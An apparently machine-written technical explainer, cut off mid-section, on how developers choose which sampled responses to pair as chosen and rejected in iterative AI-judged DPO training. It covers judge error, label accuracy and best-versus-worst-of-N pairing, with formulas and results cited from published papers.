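# Choosing Which Sampled Responses to Pair in Iterative AI-Labeled Preference Training

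## How a round of AI-labeled preference training works

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. The developer first trains the model on a large body of text, then fine-tunes it on example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, the developer takes two answers to the same prompt, one labeled better than the other, and adjusts the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The labels used to come mostly from people. Many developers now get them from another AI system, the judge, which costs less and can label as many answers as the model can produce.

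Researchers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. They can train it in rounds. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the judge labels the answers, and training on the labels yields a slightly better policy, which answers the next batch. A prompt may have eight or more candidate responses, but training needs only two of them, so each round requires choosing which two to pair.

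### One round, step by step

A round begins with the developer sampling N responses from the policy for each prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different response each time. N is usually small. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of Japanese and English models, uses four responses per prompt. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also uses four, and *Humanline* (2025) uses eight.

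The judge then rates the responses. The two main kinds of judge are prompted language models and trained reward models. A prompted language model takes a response and grading instructions and outputs a written score. LLM-jp-4 used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to grade helpfulness from 1 to 10. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the policy to grade its own responses out of five, and averaged three grades for each response because they varied between runs. A trained reward model, which the *Humanline* recipe uses, is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Either kind of judge can also compare two responses directly. Scoring is common partly because eight responses need only eight gradings, while comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons.

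The next step is to form pairs, each with a preferred response, called chosen, and another, called rejected. A common rule, best versus worst of N, takes the highest-scored of the N samples as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. Most recipes add a filter. Yuan and colleagues dropped a prompt when the two scores were equal. The *Humanline* recipe requires the scores to differ by at least 0.01 on the reward model's scale, which removes about 18% of the prompts. The LLM-jp-4 team filtered its helpfulness data much more strictly. The top score had to exceed 6, the two scores had to differ by at least 2 points, and neither response could be more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The *CantoneseLLM v2* procedure ranks candidates by a composite of judge scores, length and the language of the model's reasoning. It produced 12,204 pairs from 60,850 prompts for the smaller of its two models.

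The developer then trains the policy on the pairs, and the trained policy starts the next round. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's responses and a third on the second's, while LLM-jp-4 had a single round of preference training. Rounds also vary in length. One round in *Humanline* covers 1,024 prompts and 32 training steps, after which the saved model (a checkpoint) becomes the new starting point. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies the length by refreshing the model that does the sampling every *s* training steps. At *s* = 1 every step uses fresh responses, and at *s* = ∞ the policy trains only on responses sampled before training began.

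### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on the pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Training minimizes this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

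The two terms in Δ have the same form, one for each response:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

*x* is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (w for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for loser). Δ is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters θ, gives to response *y*, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy, normally of the policy before training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model.

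The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, which is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which the chance that one response beats another is σ of the difference in their rewards. The DPO loss is low when the implicit rewards make the observed labels likely under this model. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, it also falls if both responses lose probability, so long as the rejected one loses more.

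The gradient, which fixes the direction of each training step, has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}\Big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. The weight sets how much a pair affects the update. If the policy and the reference model start out identical, every implicit reward is initially zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight drops to about 0.12 once the chosen response leads by 2 in implicit reward, and rises to about 0.88 if it trails by 2. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore dominate the update. With a smaller β, the log-probability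 ratios must differ more before a pair's weight falls this far. A lead of 2 requires a difference of 4 at the β of 0.5 in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, and of 20 at the β of 0.1 that Yuan and colleagues used.

The judge's scores don't appear in the loss, so the loss treats a pair scored 8.1 and 7.9 the same as a pair scored 8.1 and 5.5. The scores affect the model only through which pairs the developer builds and keeps. A pair's weight depends on how much the model disagrees with the label, even when the label is wrong. If the judge has labeled the worse response as chosen and the model already ranks the two correctly, that pair gets a large weight and trains the model to prefer the worse response.

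Recipes differ in whether they reset the reference model between rounds. *Humanline* and *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) replace it with a copy of the current policy at the start of each round, while Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, keep the original throughout. With resets, β restrains how far the policy moves within each round but not how far it moves over many rounds.

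A reference answer, which is unrelated to the reference model, is a trusted response that a person or a stronger model wrote for one prompt. Some developers check responses against it, as Lanchantin and colleagues do with mathematics problems. Others use it as the chosen response in a pair.

### How researchers score the result

Most comparisons of pairing schemes report a score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, and the baseline would score 50% against itself.

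That judge favors long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, could move the baseline model's own win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% merely by asking it to be concise or detailed. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three ingredients:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\text{model} + \text{length} + \text{instruction}\big)$$

The model term measures the tested model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term measures each instruction's relative difficulty for the two. The length term depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths, flattened so that very large differences add little extra. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions again. The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if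 its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the range from concise to detailed narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

A length-corrected win rate is still an AI judge's opinion, with one known bias reduced. Length instructions alone could shift one model's corrected score between 23% and 29%, according to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). The choice of judge matters more. When Lanchantin and colleagues graded the same models with two versions of GPT-4, the corrected win rates for their top scorer differed by 20 points or more. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to compare scores within one paper. The judge that labels the training pairs and the judge that grades the finished model may also have similar preferences, in which case training can raise the win rate by catering to those preferences.

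### Which two responses?

A response is on-policy if it comes from the current policy or the checkpoint that starts the round. Responses from any other source, such as another model, a much older checkpoint or a person, are off-policy. Papers use these terms differently. *BPO* (2024) reserves "on-policy" for training that samples from the learning policy throughout, whereas Oh and colleagues also accept samples from a recent version. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) classifies even responses generated by the model just before training as off-policy.

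The distinction matters because of distribution shift, the mismatch between the responses in the training pairs and those the current policy produces. DPO can train on text from any source, but a chosen response may be so unlike the policy's own writing that making it more probable barely changes what the policy writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this weakness for reasoning tasks. Similarly, lowering the probability of a rejected response that the policy would hardly ever produce has little effect on its visible behavior. Some shift occurs even with on-policy pairs, because the policy starts to move away from the sampling checkpoint at the first training step.

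What the judge can and cannot tell apart needs its own vocabulary. The quality gap is the true difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response, and nobody observes it directly. What a developer sees is the score gap, the difference between the judge's two scores:

$$\text{score gap} = \text{quality gap} + (\text{judge's error on chosen} - \text{judge's error on rejected})$$

A pair is a near tie when its quality gap is small compared with the judge's error, so the error may well determine the label. Label accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response labeled "chosen" is the better one.

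Suppose a tenant asks how to bleed a radiator. The policy produces eight responses, and a prompted language model grades each one ten times on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages are 8.1, 7.9, 7.9, 7.8, 7.6, 7.5, 7.4 and 6.2. The first seven responses give much the same correct instructions in different words, and the eighth omits the step of turning the heating off first. The developer also has three responses from other sources: one from a different model, scored 8.0, one from an old checkpoint of the policy, scored 5.5, and a reference answer by a heating engineer, scored 8.6.

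| Scheme | Chosen | Rejected | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best versus worst of eight | 8.1 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Best versus a merely poor response | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Random pair (one possible draw) | 7.9 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Another model's response as chosen | 8.0 (other model) | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Deliberately weaker response as rejected | 8.1 | 5.5 (old checkpoint) | 2.6 |
| Reference answer as chosen | 8.6 (engineer) | 6.2 | 2.4 |

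The merely poor response is chosen by a rule from *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which is to draw five of the samples at random and reject the one with the lowest score. With only eight samples, the five will often include the response scored 6.2, which makes the pair the same as best versus worst. The table shows the most likely outcome when they do not. Random pairing can produce any of 28 pairs, of which 19 have a score gap of half a point or less, including one exact tie.

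Without the single 6.2, best versus worst would pair 8.1 with 7.4, and the score gap would shrink from 1.9 to 0.7. Even the 1.9 gap is too small for the LLM-jp-4 rule, which requires at least 2 points. Applied to these scores, that rule would discard the pair and keep only the ones with the old checkpoint and the engineer. The other model's response doesn't widen the gap, because it scores below the policy's own best. If the developer added it to the pool, it would be neither the highest nor the lowest, so it would not be used in training.

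Developers must trade off how well pairs fit the current policy against how easily the judge can label them. Pairs sampled from the policy contain responses it might well write, so training on them changes its actual behavior. But as the policy improves over the rounds, its samples grow closer in quality, and more pairs become near ties that the judge can easily mislabel. Using a much weaker or much better response from another source makes the judge's decision easier, but the policy then trains on text it would seldom have written and may learn less about the choices it still gets wrong.

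## Why later rounds give the judge closer pairs, and what that does to its labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured how fast a policy's best and worst responses become similar. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds on best-versus-worst pairs, using the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, in which the policy judges its own responses. An outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, then rescored each round's pairs with a five-point grading prompt. The score gap between the chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold over the four rounds.

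As the score gap fell, the model's representations of the chosen and rejected responses also grew more alike. A representation is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. Wang and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to preference training, which makes a model's responses less varied.

Some of the ninefold drop may come from how they measured it. The policy picked the pairs, so if it became worse at finding its own best and worst responses, the gap in the outside judge's scores would shrink even if the responses stayed as varied. Scores for good responses also bunch up at the top of a scale that stops at five. But a ceiling on the scores wouldn't make the representations converge, and human annotators have noticed the same narrowing. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected human comparisons in batches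 and used its latest chat models to generate responses for each new batch. As the models improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs "negligibly better" or unsure.

### Does a smaller gap stop the training?

Wang and colleagues argue that convergence eventually brings DPO to a halt. Their argument concerns the direction part of the DPO gradient, and they prove an upper limit on its size:

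$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|\;\le\; C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, and *C* is a constant that depends on the pair. The proof uses the straight line between them. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most *C* along that line, the gradients at its ends differ by at most *C* times its length. As the two representations converge, the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one therefore come closer to canceling.

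The bound relies on strong assumptions, including a one-to-one match between texts and representations and a gradient that varies smoothly with the representation. The proof also uses a formula for continuous quantities, although text is discrete. *C* is finite for each pair but may differ between pairs and between rounds, so halving the distance does not necessarily halve the gradient. The experiment tracked cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two representations, not on the distance used in the bound.

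In practice the model kept improving, though more slowly. Its length-controlled win rate was 8.7% before the first round and 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% after rounds one to four. The fourth round added more than the third, even though the score gap had almost closed.

One reason may be that two responses can be close in quality without being close in content. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works out the DPO update for a simplified policy, in which training adjusts a list of weights *v* on the features of a response. If δ is the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected response, and η is the step size, then one training step on the pair changes the weights by

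$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\, v^{\top}\delta)\,\delta$$

The σ factor in this expression is the pair's weight, and it starts at one half. The size of the first step therefore depends only on how much the two responses differ, in any respect, and the expression has no separate term for the difference in quality. Two correct answers about bleeding a radiator, one a numbered list and the other a chatty paragraph, can move the policy as far as a correct answer and a dangerous one. A near tie like this produces a full-sized update whether or not its label is right.

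### A simple model of label accuracy

How often the judge gets the direction right depends on how its error compares with the spread of quality among the responses. Suppose that the true quality of the policy's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation *q*. The judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation *e*. Draw two responses at random and label the higher-scored one "chosen". The quality gap and the score gap then have a correlation of *r*, and a standard result for bell curves gives the probability that they have the same sign, which is the label accuracy:

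$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac12+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi},\qquad r=\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+e^2}}$$

Only the ratio of *q* to *e* matters:

| Spread of quality compared with judge's error | *r* | Label accuracy of a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as large | 0.95 | 90% |
| Equal | 0.71 | 75% |
| One third as large | 0.32 | 60% |
| One ninth as large | 0.11 | 54% |

In this table, the judge's error stays the same in every round, but its labels become closer to random because the responses become closer in quality.

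The model also suggests that the responses have converged less than a ninefold drop in the score gap implies. The policy's own judge forms each training pair from the responses it rates best and worst. In this model, the expected quality gap between those two is proportional to *r* × *q*, and both factors fall as the responses converge. If the spread starts out equal to the judge's error, a 3.5-fold fall in spread would shrink that gap ninefold and lower the label accuracy of a random pair from 75% to about 59%. These estimates assume that the outside judge's errors are unrelated to those of the judge that picked the pairs.

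The model leaves out three features of real judges. First, a judge may make the same error on both responses, for example by overrating every answer to an easy question. This error cancels out of the score gap and doesn't affect the label. Second, a judge may be biased, for example toward long answers, which pushes many labels the same way. Third, real judges often give whole-number scores, so two responses can tie. Discarding these ties, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces the training data instead of adding wrong labels.

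### How real judges do on close pairs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives figures to compare with the model. GPT-5, a prompted language model, scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and reference scores for the same responses was 0.47 across the whole dataset, but only 0.27 within a single prompt, which is where a developer forms pairs. Most of the variation in both sets of scores came from differences between prompts, so much of the overall agreement came from GPT-5 giving higher scores on prompts whose responses were generally good.

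For a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the formula predicts a label accuracy of about 59%. GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs where neither set of scores had a tie. But it used only about 20 distinct scores and tied the two responses in two thirds of all pairs. Counting its ties as coin flips lowers agreement to 55.2%. The four responses came from three model setups, two of them based on the same model. The within-prompt correlation was similar, at 0.29, in a small pilot with 24 prompts, a weaker judge (GPT-4.1-mini) and responses from a single model.

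Accuracy also rises with the quality gap, as the model predicts. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two responses directly, it was right on 66.3% of pairs with a small gap in reference scores and 94.1% of pairs with a large gap. Trained reward models show the same pattern. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with human annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had rated "significantly better" and 54.7% of those they had rated "negligibly better" or unsure. Some of that decline comes from the annotators, who also agreed with one another less when the two responses were similar.

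A judge's confidence is little help in finding doubtful labels. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models which of two passages better answered a search query, showing each pair in both orders. The models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of pairs, and more often when the passages were closer in relevance. In about three quarters of these contradictions, the model gave its answer a probability above 95% both times.

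Mathematics problems can reveal a judge's bias because their right answers are known. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges solutions from two models and looked at the problems that exactly one model had solved. When the stronger model was right, the judges' accuracy rose with the gap in the models' overall ability, and for one judge it sometimes approached 100%. When the weaker model was right, accuracy was often below 20%. The judges could also answer that both solutions were right or both wrong, so an incorrect verdict did not necessarily mean choosing the wrong solution. Even so, independent error can't explain why accuracy depended so much on which model was right. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly, and they could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from features of style alone.

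The mathematics result suggests that wider pairs are not always easier to label. A wide gap between two *models* helps the judge only when the better model also gave the better response. If both responses come from one policy, the judge cannot favor one for coming from a stronger model, though it may still favor one for its style.

### Whether mistakes on close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that even a good judge should be expected to label close pairs inconsistently, and that this does little harm when the goal is to rank texts or systems. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the difference in strength between the two items. A reversal between near equals therefore has almost no effect, while a reversal between a strong and a weak item is evidence of a bad judge.

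They tested this with six small and mid-sized models on two sets of 200 texts that people had already rated, school reading passages and student essays. Each model judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma-3-4B did so for only 9% and 46%, yet its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was far more consistent. Over the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the ranking. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few cases.

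Mislabeling a near tie does little direct harm to quality in preference training, since the policy learns to prefer a response that is only slightly worse. But labeling errors are harder to correct than in a ranking. A ranking combines many comparisons of each text into one score, so a wrong loss to one neighbor can be offset by a wrong win against another. In preference training, a pair of responses usually appears once, with one label, and only pairs from other prompts can correct an error in that label.

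Training on other prompts does correct random errors, but the errors still weaken the training signal. If a share *a* of the labels is right and the errors fall at random, the wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, so the average push on the policy is 2*a* − 1 times what perfect labels would give. That is half at 75% accuracy and one fifth at 60%. Because random noise averages out only with the square root of the number of pairs, matching the signal-to-noise ratio of perfect labels at 60% accuracy would take roughly 25 times as many pairs.

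A judge's errors on close pairs don't cancel out if they are biased. Brocai and Becker mention a judge that is accurate on distant pairs but settles close ones by a poor rule of thumb, such as length, and they rightly call it a much better judge for ranking than one with the opposite pattern. But if that rule is length, the judge's labels in late rounds, when most pairs are close, would mostly teach the policy to write longer answers. Brocai and Becker make no claim about training, and they expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

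Training results suggest that DPO works less well on close pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-scored responses, into three groups by score gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the gap, the lower the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with or without the length correction. About half the pairs in the dataset differ by less than one point. When Pang and colleagues instead used the closest pairs to train the model to imitate the chosen response, its performance improved. This suggests that the comparison was the problem, since the model could still learn from the chosen responses. However, UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so its close pairs may not resemble those that a single policy produces in its fourth round.

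Mislabeled pairs and near ties may also need different treatment. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates during training whether each label is correct, reversed or close to a tie, and adjusts the direction and strength of the update accordingly. Its models won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against models trained with ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

### How wrong labels reach the next round

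In iterative training, labeling errors in one round can affect later rounds, because the policy trained on the wrong labels generates the next round's responses. If the recipe also resets the reference model to that policy, the earlier mistake no longer counts as a departure from the reference in DPO.

A formula behind DPO shows how such errors add up. If training on a round's labels ran to completion, the new policy would be the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The reward here is the one that the labels imply. When the reference model is reset every round, these factors multiply, and after *T* rounds

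$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $r_t$ is the reward implied by the labels in round *t*. A judge that gives long answers the same small bonus every round will have given them four bonuses after four rounds. Errors that vary at random between rounds partly cancel and grow only with the square root of the number of rounds. If the reference model stays fixed, the sum shrinks to its last term, and earlier errors survive only through the responses that the policy offers for labeling. Real training stops well short of completion, so the formula describes a tendency.

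Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing a fixed share of them. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds, using the previous round's policy as the reference model and a trained reward model to label the new pairs after each round. The table gives the win rate against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
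|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The first round fits the cancellation rule well. Without reversals, the policy gained 8.2 points. Reversing 10% of the labels should leave 80% of that gain, or 6.6 points, and reversing 30% should leave 40%, or 3.3 points. The actual gains were 6.8 and 3.0. By the third round, the rule overestimates the win rates. It predicts about 61% and 56%, but the policies reached 59.7% and 53.2%, both lower than in the second round. This is consistent with errors accumulating, although the shortfall is small and comes from one small model.

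It's less clear that the reference model is the cause. Fu and Xue also tried a reference model that blends the policies from all earlier rounds. With 10% of labels reversed, it raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%. But it also raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% with no labels reversed, so most of the benefit can't come from undoing the added errors. Random reversals are also more severe than a real judge's mistakes, which fall mostly on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality.

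*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* also provides evidence that small tendencies can build up. It tracked personality traits such as misanthropy through repeated rounds of DPO. Traits could grow stronger when each round continued from the previous round's model, but not when each round restarted from the initial model. Restarting resets both the policy and the reference model, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

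When the policy is its own judge, wrong labels can also affect its grading. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that forcing such a model to choose between responses of similar quality makes it overconfident in noisy labels, and that the resulting bias builds up over the rounds. They offer this as a hypothesis for why self-rewarding gains can fade in models of about 7 billion parameters. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that such a model's written grades and its DPO implicit rewards disagreed on about half of the pairs. On pairs from the previous round, the policy's implicit rewards stayed close to the old labels even where its newer grades as a judge contradicted them.

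Errors don't have to accumulate. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a performance guarantee for a self-rewarding model after any number of rounds, given enough data. The proof assumes, among other things, that in every round the model gives the best answer a higher probability than the runner-up by at least some fixed margin. This is plausible for a problem with one right answer, but less plausible when a prompt has several good answers that differ mainly in wording.

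## The case for pairing the best of N samples with the worst, or with a merely poor one

When a policy's responses have grown alike, two random draws are often nearly tied in quality. The simplest remedy is to draw more responses and pair the best with the worst. Eight responses usually include one that is clearly better than average and one that is clearly worse, so this pairing widens the quality gap without using text from another source. Training then makes the policy more likely to write something it can already write and less likely to make a mistake it actually makes. A wider gap is also usually easier for the judge to label. The only extra work is generating and grading eight responses per prompt instead of two.

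### From West-of-N to LLM-jp-4

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) made an early case for pairing the best sample with the worst in *West-of-N*, though they used the pairs to train a reward model, not the policy. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses, ran a tournament among them with an existing preference model, and added the best and worst as a new training pair. They argued that human labels are noisy and expensive, that an AI judge's labels on random pairs are cheap but noisy, and that prompting a model for one good and one bad answer gives off-policy pairs. Their own pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons by up to about 2.3%, while earlier work had found a gain of roughly 1% from doubling the human data.

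Suppose the judge estimates the probability that one response beats another, and its estimate is never off by more than ε. Pace and colleagues also proved that, as N approaches infinity, the chance that the best-versus-worst pair has the right label is at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.1, that is at least 80%.

If the policy can produce at least one pair whose order is beyond dispute, the judge gives that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. The pair the judge rates most lopsided must score at least as high, so its true probability is at least 1 − 2ε. If the policy's most lopsided pair has a true probability of only *p*, the same steps give a bound of *p* − 2ε. After several rounds of convergence, *p* may be well below 1.

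In the same year, Yuan and colleagues used the method to train the policy itself, with four samples per prompt. Their starting model, built on Llama 2 70B, had a win rate of 9.94% on AlpacaEval 2, without the length correction. The win rate rose to 15.38% after one round of DPO on only 3,964 new pairs, and to 20.44% after a second round on only 6,942. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. They didn't train a comparison model on random pairs, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from pairing the best sample with the worst.

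Best versus worst has since become a standard method. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) adopts it and cites earlier findings that five samples per prompt are enough for large gains. *BEACON* (2025) uses best versus worst of 16 as the baseline for its own method, which draws between 3 and 16 samples depending on the prompt.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) paired the highest-scored of four responses with the lowest. If several tied for lowest, it used up to two of them as rejected responses, each in its own pair. Helpfulness pairs had to pass the strict filters described earlier, including the two-point minimum gap. For safety prompts, which the judge scored from 1 to 5, the top score had to exceed 3 and the gap had to be at least 1. The judge was also told not to mark a response down for the length of its reasoning. This produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller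 model and 144,131 for the larger one. Liu and colleagues did not compare this pairing rule with any other, so their results show only that the recipe is practical at scale.

Their pair counts suggest that such filters become harder to satisfy as a model improves. The smaller model produced 2,251 usable pairs from a set of Japanese mathematics problems when it reasoned briefly, 1,200 at medium effort and 478 at high effort. The larger model produced 1,328, 750 and 324. This is probably because a stronger model, or one that reasons longer, more often gets all four answers right, and four right answers seldom differ by two points in score. Other causes are possible. The counts don't show how many prompts were used at each level, and a limit on total length would have removed more of the long-reasoning pairs.

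### What more samples buy

The benefit of a larger N can be estimated by assuming, as in the earlier model of label accuracy, that quality and judge error both follow bell curves. Let $d_N$ be the expected distance between the highest and lowest of N scores, measured in standard deviations of the scores. As before, *q* is the spread of true quality and *e* the spread of the judge's error. A high score is partly high quality and partly lucky error, so the best estimate of the true quality gap is the score gap multiplied by $q^2/(q^2+e^2)$. For a pair with the average score gap, the chance that the label is right works out to

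$$\text{label accuracy}=\Phi\!\Big(\frac{d_N}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{q}{e}\Big)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| N | Expected range (standard deviations) | Label accuracy if *q* = *e* | Label accuracy if *q* = *e*/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 79% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 93% | 69% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 95% | 71% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 98% | 75% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 99% | 80% |
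| 200 | 5.49 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Accuracy averaged over all pairs is a little lower, because narrow pairs lose more than wide pairs gain. It is 75% for two samples and *q* = *e*, as in the earlier table for random pairs.

The expected range grows fastest over the first few samples. Going from two samples to eight widens it by 1.7 standard deviations, and the next 192 samples add only 2.6. When the judge's error is as large as the spread of quality, eight samples are enough to make the labels almost always right, which is the strongest argument for pairing the best with the worst.

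The method is much weaker once the responses have converged. With *q* = *e*/3, a quarter of the pairs from eight samples have the wrong label, and judge error makes up nine tenths of the score gap on average. The judge has often overrated the top response and underrated the bottom one, so selecting the extremes also selects the judge's mistakes. If the judge favors longer answers, for example, the pairs will mostly contrast long answers with short ones. A length filter like the one in LLM-jp-4 protects against that bias but not against others.

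A minimum score gap doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a 10-point scale, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.9. The highest and lowest of eight scores will differ by 2.7 points on average, enough to pass a two-point filter, but the expected difference in true quality is only 0.27 points. A pair scored exactly two points apart is labeled correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 87% if true quality also had a standard deviation of 0.9. Because responses are closer in quality in later rounds, the same threshold lets through a larger share of wrong labels.

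A more accurate judge helps more than a larger N. With *q* = *e*/3, raising N from 8 to 200 increases label accuracy from 75% to 90%. Halving the judge's error with N still at 8 increases it to 91%.

### Best versus worst at larger N

According to these calculations, more samples should never hurt. Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* with four starting models: fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the instruction-following versions released by their developers. They sampled responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and ran one round of DPO. With few samples, the results strongly favor pairing the best response with the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

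| Starting model | Before DPO | Best versus worst of 2 | Best versus worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

With only two samples per prompt, pairing the best with the worst means using a random pair labeled by the reward model. Increasing the number of samples from two to five raised the win rate by 13 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by about 1 point for the fine-tuned Mistral.

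Extra samples eventually stopped helping. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The fine-tuned Llama fluctuated as N rose to 200, the fine-tuned Mistral tended to get worse, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining.

To find out which end of the batch was responsible, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They then picked seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They trained each of the four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 trained models.

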